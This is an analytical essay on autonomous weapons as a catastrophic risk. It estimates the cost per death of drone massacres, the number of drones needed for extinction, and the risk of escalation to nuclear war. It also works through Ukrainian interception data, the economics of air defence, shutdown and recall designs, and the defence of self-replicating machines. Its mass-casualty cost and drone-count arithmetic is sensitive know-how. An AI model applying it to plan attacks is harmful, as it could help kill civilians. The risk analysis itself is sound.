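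Even in one city, the drones would face practical difficulties, several of which a reader listed in reply to Anthony Aguirre's online essay on these weapons. The cheapest drones have so little range that an attack from a single place could cover only a limited area. At any moment most people are in buildings or vehicles. The first explosions would warn everyone else, and people would spread the alarm by phone. They would then only have to stay inside until the drones' batteries ran out, which might take minutes.

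Turchin thought shelter would help much less. He argued that people can't live in their basements for more than a few days, and that only a few thousand people in the world could have really good protection. He allowed hundreds of drones for each person in a bunker, warship or defended base, but assumed that only some millions of people would be in such places, so attacking them would add only about a billion drones to his total of 10 billion.

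The two are describing different weapons. Shelter works well against drones that fly for ten minutes. Drones that could wait outside for days would defeat it, but they would be larger and more expensive, and would have to survive rain, wind and cold. Turchin described the weapon as cheap in one part of the article and as long-lasting in another. He also divided people too readily into protected and exposed, because an ordinary house with its doors shut gives some protection against a very small drone.

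Finding people is probably the easiest part of an autonomous weapon's task. Much of the difficulty in building a lawful one lies in getting it to tell soldiers from civilians and judge whether an attack is justified. Aguirre (2020), in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*, points out that a weapon can be effective long before it can do those things. A commander who wanted to kill indiscriminately wouldn't need a weapon with those abilities.

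### What each death would cost

Aguirre compared drones with nuclear weapons by cost. He supposed that mass production could bring the price of a small lethal drone down to $100. He then assumed that half of the drones succeed, and doubled the cost to cover delivery:

cost per death = (price × delivery multiplier) / share of drones that kill = ($100 × 2) / 0.5 = $400

At that price, killing 100,000 people would cost $40 million, or $400 per death. For comparison, he cited an estimate that a 100-kiloton nuclear explosion over San Francisco would kill 200,000 people, and put the price of a warhead at tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, on top of billions for development. A $100 million warhead that killed 200,000 people would cost $500 per death, about the same as his drones.

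The 50% has to cover breakdowns, range, shelter, defences and attacks that only injure. Separating these factors changes the result considerably, so the next table keeps Aguirre's formula but multiplies together a share for each one. Nobody has published measurements for an attack of this kind, so the percentages in the last two columns are invented and only show how sensitive the result is.

| | Aguirre | Moderate losses | Heavy losses |
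|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a drone | $100 | $100 | $500 |
| Delivery multiplier | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Drones that work | – | 80% | 80% |
| Of those, share with an exposed person in range | – | 25% | 10% |
| Of those, share that get past defences | – | 50% | 20% |
| Of those, share that kill | – | 50% | 50% |
| Share of all drones that kill | 50% | 5% | 0.8% |
| Cost per death | $400 | $6,000 | about $310,000 |
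| Drones for 100,000 deaths | 200,000 | 2 million | 12.5 million |
| Cost of 1 million deaths | $400 million | $6 billion | about $310 billion |

Even the moderate assumptions together multiply the cost by 15. The heavy ones multiply it by nearly 800, and no country could easily pay that much to kill a million people. But a large state could easily afford $6 billion. It could also produce the 20 million drones that money would buy, since Ukraine hopes to make that many in a year.

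The table's averages can also mislead, because jamming may stop nearly every drone of the same design or none of them. An attack could therefore fail almost completely or do much more harm than the middle column shows, depending on the victims' defences.

Founders Pledge reports that Ukrainian drones can kill a Russian soldier for around $1,000, and treats this as nearly confirming Aguirre's $400. But $1,000 can hardly be the average for all the drones Ukraine builds. Even at only $100 each, 10 million drones a year would cost $1 billion, and at $1,000 per death they would kill a million soldiers, which is more than most estimates of Russian deaths in the whole war. The figure more likely describes successful units or particular kinds of strike. It is also a poor guide to the cost of attacking a distant city, because it concerns soldiers near a front line where thousands of trained people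 are looking for them.

Civilian deaths in Ukraine are far below the catastrophic range. *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026), from the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine, counted at least 372 civilians killed in October 2026, about twice as many as in October 2025. The total since February 2022 is almost 18,000, according to Global Issues' *Ukraine* (2026). These figures include deaths from missiles, shells and bombs as well as drones. They show that a war can involve millions of drones a year without killing a million civilians, but not what would happen if an army used its drones to kill as many civilians as possible.

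### Who would give the order

A government that wants to threaten mass death already has better-tested ways to do it, which Maas and colleagues regard as a strong disincentive to using autonomous weapons for this purpose. They quote estimates of $18 million to $53 million for a North Korean nuclear warhead and less than $5 million for one type of American bomb. Drones might match the destruction at Hiroshima or Nagasaki, but they would fall far short of most modern nuclear weapons. Maas and colleagues therefore expect armed forces to add drones to their existing deterrents, not replace them. A country attacked with drones could also retaliate as it would against any other mass killing.

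Aguirre replies in effect that drones are more tempting than nuclear weapons because they are less destructive. A nuclear bomb kills everyone in a city and ruins the place its owner might want to capture, whereas drones would leave the buildings standing and could attack some people while sparing others. He thinks this would ease some of the moral doubts that discourage mass killing, especially if the attacker already believes a group deserves to die.

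Terrorists have fewer reasons for restraint but also much less capacity. Maas and colleagues doubt that any group without state backing could prepare an attack on a global scale, or even hide the preparations. Smaller attacks are more plausible. Founders Pledge cites a forecast on the prediction site Metaculus that gives a 75% chance of slaughterbots killing more than 50 people outside a war before 2035. Fifty deaths would be an atrocity, but a million is 20,000 times as many. An earlier forecast highlighted by Founders Pledge, about an autonomous assassination by 2025, was also wrong, or at least early, because no such assassination happened by then.

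The most worrying case may be a government attacking people it already controls. Maas and colleagues list internal repression and genocide among the possibilities that researchers have neglected. In Rwanda in 1994, killers murdered at least half a million people in about a hundred days, many of them with machetes. The organisers needed a great many people willing to kill, but no expensive weapons. In an online exchange about autonomous weapons, one participant remarked that "You can already kill someone for a quarter", meaning the price of a bullet. Another answered that the main cost of killing someone with a bullet is labour, which autonomous weapons reduce. The second point seems more important, because a government with an autonomous army would no longer have to persuade soldiers to kill. Its victims might also have no air defences.

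Such a massacre could kill more than a million people. It would then count as a global catastrophe under Maas and colleagues' definition only if it happened in several regions.

The other half of the fourth premise is loss of control. Turchin points out that if a robotic army large enough to kill everyone already existed, it could be turned against people without a superintelligent AI, perhaps by a fairly simple malicious program, a mistaken command or a hacker. During the Cold War, he estimates, the Soviet Union built about 100 times as many nuclear weapons as it needed, partly so that enough would survive a first strike. He expects an arms race in drones to create a similar surplus.

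Bogosian (2017), in *Nothing Wrong With AI Weapons*, thinks people exaggerate the danger from hackers. Fighter jets and power stations also contain computers, military equipment is usually better protected than civilian equipment, and a machine able to reason about its duties might be as suspicious of a strange order as a soldier. The first two points are reasonable for a single weapon, but a million drones running the same software may all have a flaw that lets an attacker in. The third assumes machines with far better judgement than a cheap drone is likely to have. Turchin's scenario is still limited, because an army's drones would be scattered among depots, many of the drones would be uncharged or unarmed, and a rogue program couldn't load them onto ships.

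### The argument that they would save lives

Bogosian, who served in an artillery unit, argues that campaigners shouldn't try to ban autonomous weapons. He disclosed that he had just started on a research proposal for the US Army, but said his opinions predated it. Critics fear that governments will start more wars if they lose machines instead of soldiers. He answers that machines cost money too, and that replacing soldiers removes many of the deaths in each war. Assuming that civilians make up half of the dead, he calculates that robots would increase total deaths only if governments counted the saving from losing machines instead of soldiers as more than a third of the whole cost of war. He thinks total deaths could either rise or fall.

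He also sees some advantages. A government can pay compensation for a destroyed machine, so a clash between robots might be easier to settle than one that killed soldiers. Governments that banned autonomous weapons could still protect their soldiers by using remotely controlled ones, which would make war just as tempting. Armed forces might also develop strict safety and reliability tests that would be useful for other kinds of AI.

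The point about remote control is good and weakens any argument against autonomy that rests only on sparing the attacker's soldiers. The casualty calculation is less convincing because it treats wars as roughly alike, so that fewer deaths in each war can offset more frequent wars. But a few very large wars have caused a large share of all war deaths, and a small rise in the chance of another could outweigh the lives saved over decades of smaller wars. His hope for careful testing also depends on armies having time for it, which an arms race might not allow.

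### Massacre, global catastrophe and extinction

There is ample evidence that autonomous weapons could be used to carry out a massacre. A large state could make or buy a few million small drones. If it sent them against a poorly defended city or a captive population, they could kill 100,000 people even with the moderate losses in the table. A long campaign by a state with a large arms industry could plausibly kill a million, though nobody has come close to trying it.

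Killing 800 million people, about a tenth of the world's population, would take 16 billion drones and nearly $5 trillion, assuming moderate drone losses. No country could build that force today. Automated factories that doubled every year might make it possible within a couple of decades, though other countries would see them growing.

Extinction is harder again, because the last survivors would be the most difficult to find. Suppose that each drone picks a person at random and has a probability *p* of killing, and that there are *k* drones for every person on Earth. The share of people who survive is then about

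e^(−*kp*)

With *p* at 0.5, Aguirre's success rate, killing 90% of humanity takes 4.6 drones per person. Bringing the expected number of survivors below one takes 46 per person, or about 380 billion drones. If the drones coordinated perfectly and attacked a person again only after a failed attempt, two per person would be enough. But *p* would not stay at 0.5. Turchin lists submarines and very remote islands as places where some people might survive, and adding more drones would make no difference in places that drones can't reach.

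Turchin concluded that drones alone were unlikely to cause extinction and put the chance at roughly 1%. That figure is his own judgement, because the model contains no probabilities. The extinction scenario also requires advanced AI to arrive late, countries to build enormous stockpiles and somebody to accidentally order an attack on everyone. He thought it much more likely that drones would contribute to the collapse of civilisation in a world war, alongside nuclear and biological weapons.

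### From faster fighting to nuclear war

Maas and colleagues reached a similar conclusion. They think swarms of autonomous weapons are unlikely to cause a global catastrophe by themselves in the near future, but they see a significantly higher risk where military AI interacts with nuclear weapons. A 1962 American plan to use the whole US nuclear arsenal would have killed an estimated 285 million people in the target countries alone. Autonomous weapons could contribute to a global catastrophe by making such a war more likely, even if they killed few people themselves.

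Aguirre explains how this might happen. An army normally wants its weapons to be predictable, but when they fight other autonomous weapons, the enemy can exploit that predictability. Each side therefore has a reason to make its weapons less predictable, and also to make them react faster than the other side's. The two forces could then respond to each other in ways neither owner foresaw, too quickly for anyone to step in. Suppose that two drone patrols meet near a border and a sensor fault makes one of them fire. The two sides' drones return each other's fire, and by the time the generals learn of it, they may be facing a battle and having to guess whether the enemy intended it.

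A battle between machines becomes a nuclear crisis if it threatens nuclear forces. Turchin suggests that a country might launch a surprise drone attack to destroy an opponent's nuclear weapons. The opponent, knowing this, might strike before its drone defences fell too far behind. Even a conventional attack could have the same effect if it happened to hit radars or communications that the other side needs for its nuclear weapons. Leaders who thought they were about to lose the ability to retaliate would have very little time to decide.

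Human control over the launch decision doesn't remove this pressure. Joe Biden, then the American president, and Chinese President Xi Jinping publicly agreed to keep people in charge of nuclear launches, a commitment that Founders Pledge welcomes. This should prevent a machine from starting a nuclear war directly, but a president could still take only a few minutes to decide whether to launch, based on machine-written reports and a battle that machines had started.

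Bogosian draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same speed. He accepts that machines could make violence start sooner, but he expects leaders to find it easier to back down when nobody has died. That might be true of a skirmish at sea, but it seems less likely when the destroyed machines were guarding missiles, because losing them would be dangerous even if nobody died.

Aguirre tried to put numbers on the risk. He took estimates of between 0.5% and 20% for the chance of a nuclear war between major powers over the next few decades, and assumed that a large one would kill between 1 and 7 billion people in its first year. If *P* is the chance of war, *D* the number of deaths and *x* the proportional increase in the chance caused by autonomous weapons, the expected number of extra deaths is

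*P* × *D* × *x*

An increase of a tenth gives 500,000 extra deaths with his lowest figures and about 140 million with his highest.

The reader who had criticised his drone scenario objected to this too. About 87,000 people a year were dying in wars involving states, and if automation prevented a quarter of those deaths, it would save about 650,000 lives over 30 years. The reader also thought realistic estimates of nuclear risk were close to the low end. With Aguirre's lowest figures, autonomous weapons would therefore save slightly more lives than they took.

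At the lowest figures, a 13% relative increase in the risk of nuclear war would cancel out the lives autonomous weapons would save. With a 5% chance of war and 2 billion deaths, an increase of only 0.65% would be enough. Aguirre's death tolls may be too high, since they probably depend on smoke from burning cities ruining harvests around the world. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* treats a catastrophic nuclear winter as unlikely with today's arsenals. But even if a nuclear war killed 300 million people, about as many as under the 1962 plan, an increase of a little over 4% would be enough at a 5% chance of war.

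Nobody has measured *x*, and Bogosian would say that it might be negative, in which case the same multiplication would count in favour of autonomous weapons. The claim that automation would prevent a quarter of war deaths is also a guess. Still, a small change in the chance of nuclear war can outweigh a large change in deaths from ordinary wars, so the effect on escalation matters more than the number of soldiers the machines replace. That effect depends heavily on where armies deploy the weapons. A gun that shoots down missiles approaching a ship gives the ship's crew more time to think, but a swarm that could reach another country's missile silos gives that country's leaders less time to think.

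## Would such weapons be unstoppable?

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who campaigns for a ban, has argued that in the end no defence against autonomous weapons would be good enough. Popular Science's *What Might A Killerbot Arms Race Look Like?* reports his view that mature autonomous weapons would be "just as unstoppable" as nuclear ones, though the wording is the reporter's. Russell expected people to invent countermeasures, such as electromagnetic weapons or clouds of defensive drones. He did not say whether anything would work against millions of drones sent to attack a large population, only, "I feel like we don't want to find out."

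Paul Scharre, a military analyst who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, thinks it is a myth that people would be helpless against such weapons. His article *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017) responds to *Slaughterbots*, a film about tiny killer drones. According to Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018), which quotes the article, he wrote that "every military technology has a countermeasure", that the US government was already working on ways to shoot down, jam and catch small drones, and that chicken wire could defeat the ones in the film.

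Scharre was mostly thinking of terrorists, while Russell was worried about scale. In *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018), Scharre mentions an attack on a Russian air base in Syria with 13 homemade drones and predicts larger attacks with more autonomy. But he doubted that groups without state backing could ever use drones as weapons of mass destruction. In *Robots in war*, Russell points out that a million rifles are useless without a million soldiers, whereas a few people could launch a million autonomous weapons.

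Scharre's general rule is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a countermeasure's value depends on how well it works and how many the defenders have. Ballistic missiles have a countermeasure, but Ukraine stopped only 8% of those that Russia fired between September and November 2026, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026).

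"Unstoppable" can mean at least four things:

- Defenders cannot shoot down or disable enough of the weapons.
- Defenders cannot detect the weapons in time.
- Nobody can outproduce the country that makes them.
- The side that launched the weapons cannot call them back.

These can come apart. Nobody can recall a bullet, for example, but a wall will stop it.

### What Ukraine has shot down

The best evidence on shooting drones down comes from Russia's attacks on Ukrainian cities. Russia mainly uses the Shahed, an Iranian design that carries about 40 kilograms of explosive up to 2,000 kilometres. Ukraine's armed forces publish how many drones they stop, but they have an interest in looking successful, and some of their totals include decoys. Decoys made up 40% of the Shahed-type drones that Russia launched in December 2025, according to *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type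 UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026).

From August 2024 to February 2025, Ukraine stopped between 94% and 97% of these drones, but by May the figure had dropped to 82%, according to an analysis by Re: Russia (2025). The share getting through had at least tripled, from between 3% and 6% to 18%.

Ukraine recovered partly by using interceptor drones, which are small, fast aircraft that ram an attacker or explode next to it. Radar, microphones that recognise the sound of a Shahed's engine, and cameras track the attacking drone. A crew then launches an interceptor towards it, and onboard software steers the last part of the flight (Meduza, *Putin claims that Ukraine has no 'antidote' to Russia's new jet-powered drones*, 2026). Ukraine stopped 80.2% of drones in December 2025 and 90% in March 2026 (Kossov, *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%*,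 2026).

Russia responded by replacing the propeller with a jet engine. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports that Russia launched about 350 jet drones in June 2026 and 1,500 in July. The new drones fly at up to 650 kilometres per hour, while the Sting, a common Ukrainian interceptor, reaches a little over 300.

Ukraine's results against the jets have improved quickly. Fenbert (2026), in *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*, gives President Zelensky's figures for September, when Ukraine stopped about 55% of 2,730. In October it stopped 66%, according to the Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* (2026). The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026) puts the number of jets destroyed that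 month at 2,688, which implies that Russia launched about 4,100. In the last full week of November, Ukraine shot down 871 of 1,126, and 255 got through, as Vivdych (2026) reported in *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*. Daily averages give a less cheerful picture:

| 2026 | Jet drones launched per day | Share shot down | Got through per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | about 100 | 55% | about 45 |
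| October | about 130 | 66% | about 45 |
| 22–28 November | about 160 | 77% | about 36 |

The September averages are approximate because Zelensky gave his figures shortly before the month ended. Even so, the share shot down rose by 22 percentage points in two months, but the number getting through fell by only about a fifth because Russia kept launching more.

On 6 December Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, put the interception rate at 80% or more for jet-powered drones and 95% to 100% for the older type. He called the remaining 20% "a bloody awful situation". Scharre was right that defences work against hundreds of drones a day, but they work much less well for some months after each new design appears.

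A Shahed is as big as a small aircraft and attacks buildings, while the drones Russell imagined fit in a hand. Drones that small are harder to see and hit, but a closed door or a net can stop them. An overview of countermeasures on the blog Naval Gazing (2025) describes nets as "Cheap, quite effective". But a net protects only what is behind it, and nobody can put one over a whole city.

### What each interception costs

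Air defence can also fail by becoming too expensive. If an interceptor costs *c* and works with probability *q*, the average cost of shooting down one drone is *c*/*q*. The table uses prices from early 2026 and a widely quoted estimate of $35,000 for a Shahed, from CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes*. It generously assumes that the missiles and the rocket need only one shot per kill.

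| Interceptor | Price per shot | Success rate | Cost per drone shot down | Compared with a Shahed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot missile | over $3 million | 100% assumed | over $3 million | about 85 times |
| NASAMS missile | just over $1 million | 100% assumed | just over $1 million | about 30 times |
| APKWS guided rocket | $35,000 | 100% assumed | $35,000 | the same |
| Interceptor drone, official rate | $3,000–5,000 | 60% | $5,000–8,300 | 0.14 to 0.24 times |
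| Interceptor drone, February 2026 flights | $3,000–5,000 | 24% | $12,600–21,000 | 0.36 to 0.6 times |

The missile and interceptor drone prices come from C4ISRNET's *Novel interceptor drones bend air defense economics in Ukraine's favor* (2026), and the rocket's from Inside Unmanned Systems' *Counter-UAS*. Ukrainian officials say that interceptor drones succeed more than 60% of the time, but C4ISRNET reports that in February they flew about 6,300 missions and destroyed just over 1,500 drones, a success rate of 24%. The official rate may leave out flights that never found a target. The last row probably overstates the cost, because it assumes that every flight uses up an interceptor, and some may return. At either success rate, interceptor drones cost less than what they destroy.

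The ratios also depend on the price of a Shahed. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's interceptor drones now account for 30% of air defense kills* says a Shahed can cost more than $100,000. At that price, a Patriot costs about 30 times as much as its target, rather than 85 times.

Jet drones have made defence more expensive again. Shooting one down costs between $2,000 and $4 million, depending on the method, according to Mukhina (2026), in *Ukraine's top war charity names only way to save*. F-16 fighters shoot down 40% of the jet drones that Ukraine stops, and Drapatyi said that air-to-air missiles for the F-16s were in short supply. But jet drones also cost Russia several times as much as the old drones, according to estimates that Meduza cites.

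Cost ratios can mislead, because a $3 million missile is worth its price if it saves a power station or a block of flats. The bigger problem with expensive interceptors is that armies have few of them. In the first week of the Iran war in early 2026, Iran fired more than 500 ballistic missiles and nearly 2,000 drones. The defenders used over 800 Patriot missiles in three days, which Zelensky said was more than Ukraine had received in four years of war (Livingstone, 2026, *These are Ukraine's $1,000 interceptor drones the Pentagon wants to buy*).

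### Jamming a weapon that needs no radio link

Jamming drowns out radio signals. It can cut the link between a drone and its operator, or block the satellite signals the drone uses to find its position. Spoofing, a related method, sends false satellite signals to steer the drone off course. CSIS's *Drone Saturation* reports that Ukraine has relied more and more on such methods, mainly to make Shaheds miss, because there are too many to shoot down. Ukraine usually publishes one total for drones it has shot down or "suppressed", so nobody outside its armed forces can tell how many it jammed.

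Autonomy removes part of this defence. Defenders can stop a remotely controlled drone by cutting its link or attacking its operator. *The Perilous Coming Age of AI War*, an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, explains that autonomous drones have no such weak point, so defenders must find and destroy the drones themselves.

How much difference autonomy makes depends on the type of drone. Most Shaheds fly to coordinates set before launch, although Russia has fitted some with cameras and live links. Ukraine has therefore been shooting down thousands of weapons a month that do not need an operator in flight. Autonomy would matter much more near the front line, where soldiers steer most small drones by radio. Ukraine says it stopped more than 43,000 of these in October. If jamming stopped a large share of them, the same number of autonomous drones would do far more damage.

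Other electronic defences can work even against drones that have no link to an operator. Drones in a swarm may need to communicate with one another, and a 2015 essay in War on the Rocks suggests that jamming those signals could make the swarm "collapse" into separate drones that no longer cooperate. High-power microwaves can damage a drone's circuits, and one burst can affect many drones at once. *Countering the Swarm* (2025), a study by Stacie Pettyjohn and Molly Campbell for CNAS, the think tank where Scharre works, calls microwaves the technology most capable of defeating swarms. But it warns that the Pentagon tests electromagnetic weapons and other counter-drone equipment too gently, often against poor imitations of enemy drones, which creates false confidence. It concludes that no single defence works against every drone and that even American forces will not shoot them all down.

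Defenders can use autonomy too. According to Meduza, automatic guidance has made interceptors much more effective and easier to operate. But in March the commander of one of Ukraine's best interceptor units told Military Times that the unit's pilots mostly flew by hand, because AI features are nice but "sometimes they just aren't working". Reliable guidance would let defenders launch more interceptors at once than they have pilots, which may be the only way to counter a large swarm.

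### Why 99% protects against hundreds but not millions

Suppose that *N* drones attack a city and that the defence stops each one with probability *p*. The number that get through is then

*N*(1 − *p*)

If *p* is 99%, three out of 300 drones get through.

Defenders could stop about 99% of drones with interceptors that each work only 60% of the time, if they can try up to five times per drone (1 − 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.99). If they fire one at a time and stop after a hit, they would use about 1.65 interceptors per drone on average. If they don't have time to see whether each shot hits, they would have to fire all five together and would run out about three times as fast.

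With *S* interceptors and an average of *m* for each attacker, the defence can deal with only *S*/*m* attackers. Everything after that gets through, so for larger attacks the total is

*N* − *pS*/*m*

The next table assumes that *p* is 99% and *m* is 2. In the last column, the city has 100,000 interceptors, as many as Ukraine made in 2025 according to the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (2026).

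| Attacking drones | Get through if interceptors never run out | Get through with 100,000 interceptors |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3 | 3 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 50,500 |
| 1 million | 10,000 | 950,500 |
| 10 million | 100,000 | 9,950,500 |

Under the "moderate losses" assumptions used earlier for the cost of each death, about one in ten drones that get past the defences kills someone. Some of the others break down, and many find nobody exposed. An attack by 300 drones might kill nobody. A million drones would kill about 1,000 people if the interceptors never ran out, and about 95,000 if they did. Most of the difference comes from the size of the stock of interceptors, and raising *p* from 99% to 99.9% would hardly change the figure of 95,000.

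This is why a cheap, mediocre interceptor can be better than an excellent one. Inside Unmanned Systems' *2025 Proved the Case for Drone Defense* describes a hypothetical country that makes 1,000 missiles a month, each 95% likely to hit, while its enemy flies 5,000 drones. The missiles would stop 950 drones. Five thousand interceptors that worked only 60% of the time would stop 3,000.

The comparison with nuclear weapons does not hold for small drone attacks. If a defence stops 99 of 100 nuclear warheads, the last one can still destroy a city centre, but the last of 100 small drones might kill one person. Russell's comparison is more reasonable for a very large swarm, which could make up for this with numbers.

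The model overstates the defence's strength in some ways. It assumes that all 100,000 interceptors are in the city under attack, but the attacker chooses the city. A country that divided them equally among 20 cities would have 5,000 in each, enough for 2,500 drones. The interceptors also have to take off in time. If all the drones arrived within ten minutes and crews could launch 1,000 interceptors a minute, only 10,000 would take off.

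But nobody can yet send a million drones at a distant city. Russia's heaviest night in September 2025 involved just over 800, according to CEPA's *Ukraine's Air Defenses*. Ukraine makes drones by the million, but they are mostly short-range ones for the front. The model also accounts for walls, nets and shelters only through the one-in-ten figure, although these can still give protection after the interceptors run out.

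### Seeing them in time

Early in the war, Ukraine's main difficulty with Shaheds was tracking them. RUSI's *Octopus Adds an Additional Layer to Ukraine's Air Defences* explains that they flew too low for most radars to detect. Microphones and cameras helped to track them. Even so, the commander whose pilots mostly fly by hand told Military Times that the unit needed better radar.

Faster drones give defenders less warning. An old Shahed flying at 150 to 180 kilometres per hour takes between 13 and 16 minutes to reach its target if a sensor detects it 40 kilometres away. A jet-powered drone flying at 650 kilometres per hour takes less than four minutes. In that time the defenders have to confirm what they have seen, choose a weapon and get it into the air.

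Attackers can also launch from much closer to their targets. In June 2025, Ukraine smuggled drones to within a short distance of major Russian air bases before launching them. In *The Ramifications of Ukraine's Drone Attack* (2025), the security expert Bruce Schneier called for more research on disabling drones remotely and automatically. Even advanced air defences can fail. According to Scientific American, 18 drones and seven cruise missiles got past Saudi Arabia's defences in 2019 and halved the country's oil output.

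Attacks like these used dozens of weapons, or a little over a hundred in the Ukrainian case. Hiding a million would be much harder, because somebody has to build, store and move them. Harasym and colleagues report that Russia added 340 hectares of drone assembly buildings at a single site in 2026, and journalists followed the construction from satellite images. But a warning is only useful if somebody acts on it. Harasym and colleagues blame Ukraine's leaders for failing to prepare, even though the Russian military received its first jet drone in early 2025, more than a year before the mass attacks began.

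A surprise attack could plausibly destroy an air base or kill many people in one place. A force large enough to cause a global catastrophe would be much less likely to go unnoticed, though defenders might not have built enough interceptors by the time it arrived.

Trying to react faster can increase the risk of acting on a false alarm. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning computer reported five American missiles after misidentifying sunlight on clouds as rocket engines. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had several minutes to think and decided that the report was wrong. A defence that must respond to a swarm in less than four minutes might leave nobody time to question the warning.

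### Outproducing the attacker

In a long war, production matters more than existing stocks. Ukraine's economy is about a tenth the size of Russia's, by C4ISRNET's comparison. If Ukraine used only interceptor drones at $8,300 per kill, it would spend 24 cents for every dollar Russia spent on Shaheds. That would still be 2.4 times as heavy a burden relative to its economy, but foreign aid could cover the difference. With Patriots, Ukraine would spend $85 for every Russian dollar, which no ally could pay for long.

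*Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* (Zoria, 2026) reports that Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet drones and other explosive drones in 2027, according to documents Zelensky described. If all the money went on jets at $100,000 each, an invented but reasonable price, it would buy 120,000, or about 330 a day, twice as many as in late November. Ukraine would have to stop 89% of them to keep the number getting through at 36 a day. *Mass-producing affordable drone interceptors is Ukraine's next major hurdle* (The New Voice of Ukraine, 2026) quotes a member of parliament who thinks Ukraine can design interceptors that are fast enough to catch the jets, but will find it very hard to make them cheaply in large numbers.

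An attacker with enough factories could win even with drones that are individually easy to shoot down, because its advantage would come from its industry rather than its weapons. Automated factories could make that advantage grow quickly. If both sides' economies doubled every year, a defender that had to spend 24 cents to counter each dollar of the attacker's spending could just about keep up with an attacker two years ahead, but not one three years ahead. The attacker could also concentrate its drones on one place, as in the 20-city example.

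The defender has other options, such as bombing the factories, cutting off their chip supply or getting help from allies. A single country is therefore unlikely to outproduce everyone else by accident. It would need a long lead that the rest of the world missed or tolerated.

### Calling the weapons back

The owner of an autonomous weapon may be unable to stop it even if the enemy can. Scientific American points out that once a swarm is on its way, the operator can at most watch and call off the attack, and only while the communication links work. If the enemy jams those links, the owner may be unable to correct a mistake that both sides want corrected.

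An army can build in a shutdown in two basic ways. Its weapons can keep going until they receive an order to stop, or they can stop unless they keep receiving permission to continue. Requiring permission is safer because a broken link ends the attack, but it lets an enemy disable the whole force by jamming its communications, which autonomy was supposed to prevent. Armies that expect heavy jamming will therefore be tempted to choose the more dangerous design.

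A time limit is a better compromise. A clock inside the weapon can switch it off after, for example, an hour, even if nobody can communicate with it. The owner loses little if the weapon is supposed to find its target within minutes. The limit would also reduce how far a lost or malfunctioning drone could travel, though a malfunction could also prevent the clock from switching it off.

Fuel and batteries limit how long a weapon can operate, even if its designers set no limit. Small drones fly for minutes, and a Shahed with a 2,000-kilometre range can stay up for 11 to 13 hours. But this limit only applies to weapons that have to keep moving. A landmine needs no fuel and can kill someone decades after a war. An autonomous gun or underwater weapon that mostly waits could also remain dangerous for a long time. In a fully automated army, other machines might recharge the drones.

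None of these limits would help much if fighting spread within minutes. Noel Sharkey, the roboticist who wrote the Scientific American article, imagines a sensor fault in 2040 that makes one of Russia's autonomous tanks shoot down an airliner. NATO's machines respond, and jamming cuts off the commanders. Swarms of tanks are approaching six capitals 22 minutes after the first shot, long before a one-hour time limit would run out.

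The story is invented and assumes that both sides have handed over nearly all their forces to machines and lost contact with them at the same time. Sharkey also gives a more modest, real example from 2011, when two booksellers on Amazon used programs that set prices based on each other's. The programs' rules were simple and harmless separately, but together they made each price increase trigger another. Within a week, a book that usually sold for about $50 was on offer for more than $23 million, an increase of nearly 19 doublings.

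Russell compares the danger to a stock market "flash crash", in which trading programs set off one another's sales, and Scharre discussed the possibility of a "flash war" in an interview with 80,000 Hours. A war would be harder to interrupt than a crash, because nobody can halt both armies the way a stock exchange can suspend all trading. If one side recalled its weapons first, the other side could destroy them, so commanders might not dare to end the fighting even if they could.

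Weapons that nobody can recall are therefore a more serious danger than weapons that nobody can shoot down. The danger does not require millions of drones, and better air defences would not remove it. But the people who design and launch the weapons can largely control it, because they decide how long the weapons last, where they can go and whether they need permission to continue.

### When one survivor is enough

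An imperfect defence is more useful against an army than against replicators. If it stops 40% of the drones in an attack, it prevents roughly 40% of the harm, and the drones that get through cannot make more.

With replicators, the result depends on whether the defence destroys them faster than they multiply. If it destroys a fraction *p* of them in each replication time, the population changes by a factor of

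2(1 − *p*)

If a defence destroyed 40% of the replicators in each generation, the population would still grow by a factor of 1.2 per generation. With Drexler's replication time of 1,000 seconds, it would double every 63 minutes instead of every 17. The population would stay the same size at exactly 50% and shrink only above that, so a defence that fell just short of 50% would slow the growth without stopping it.

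At 99%, the factor is 0.02, and a million replicators would fall to 20,000, then 400, then 8, and then probably none, in a little over an hour. But that assumes the machines hunting them could reach every replicator. If one survived in a crack in a rock and the hunt stopped, there could be a million again in less than six hours.

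## What a defence against self-replicating machines would require

A defence against self-replicating machines must detect an outbreak, tell the replicators from everything around them, reach them, disable them and clean up afterwards. It must do all of this almost perfectly, because one surviving replicator can start a new outbreak. Drexler thought that only other machines already in place could do this quickly enough, and he called such a defence an active shield.

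*The Superswarm Option* (Marlow, 2004), an appendix to a thriller about nanotechnology, reprints the main passages from Drexler's book. Drexler compared the shield's machines to white blood cells, which patrol the body and attack invaders. He expected engineers to develop them by running both sides of an arms race in a laboratory until the defence won reliably. Taken literally, this means building the machines the shield is supposed to stop. Simulations could replace some of that work. According to Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats*, a later plan for active shields, engineers should be able to simulate advanced nanotechnology well before they can build it.

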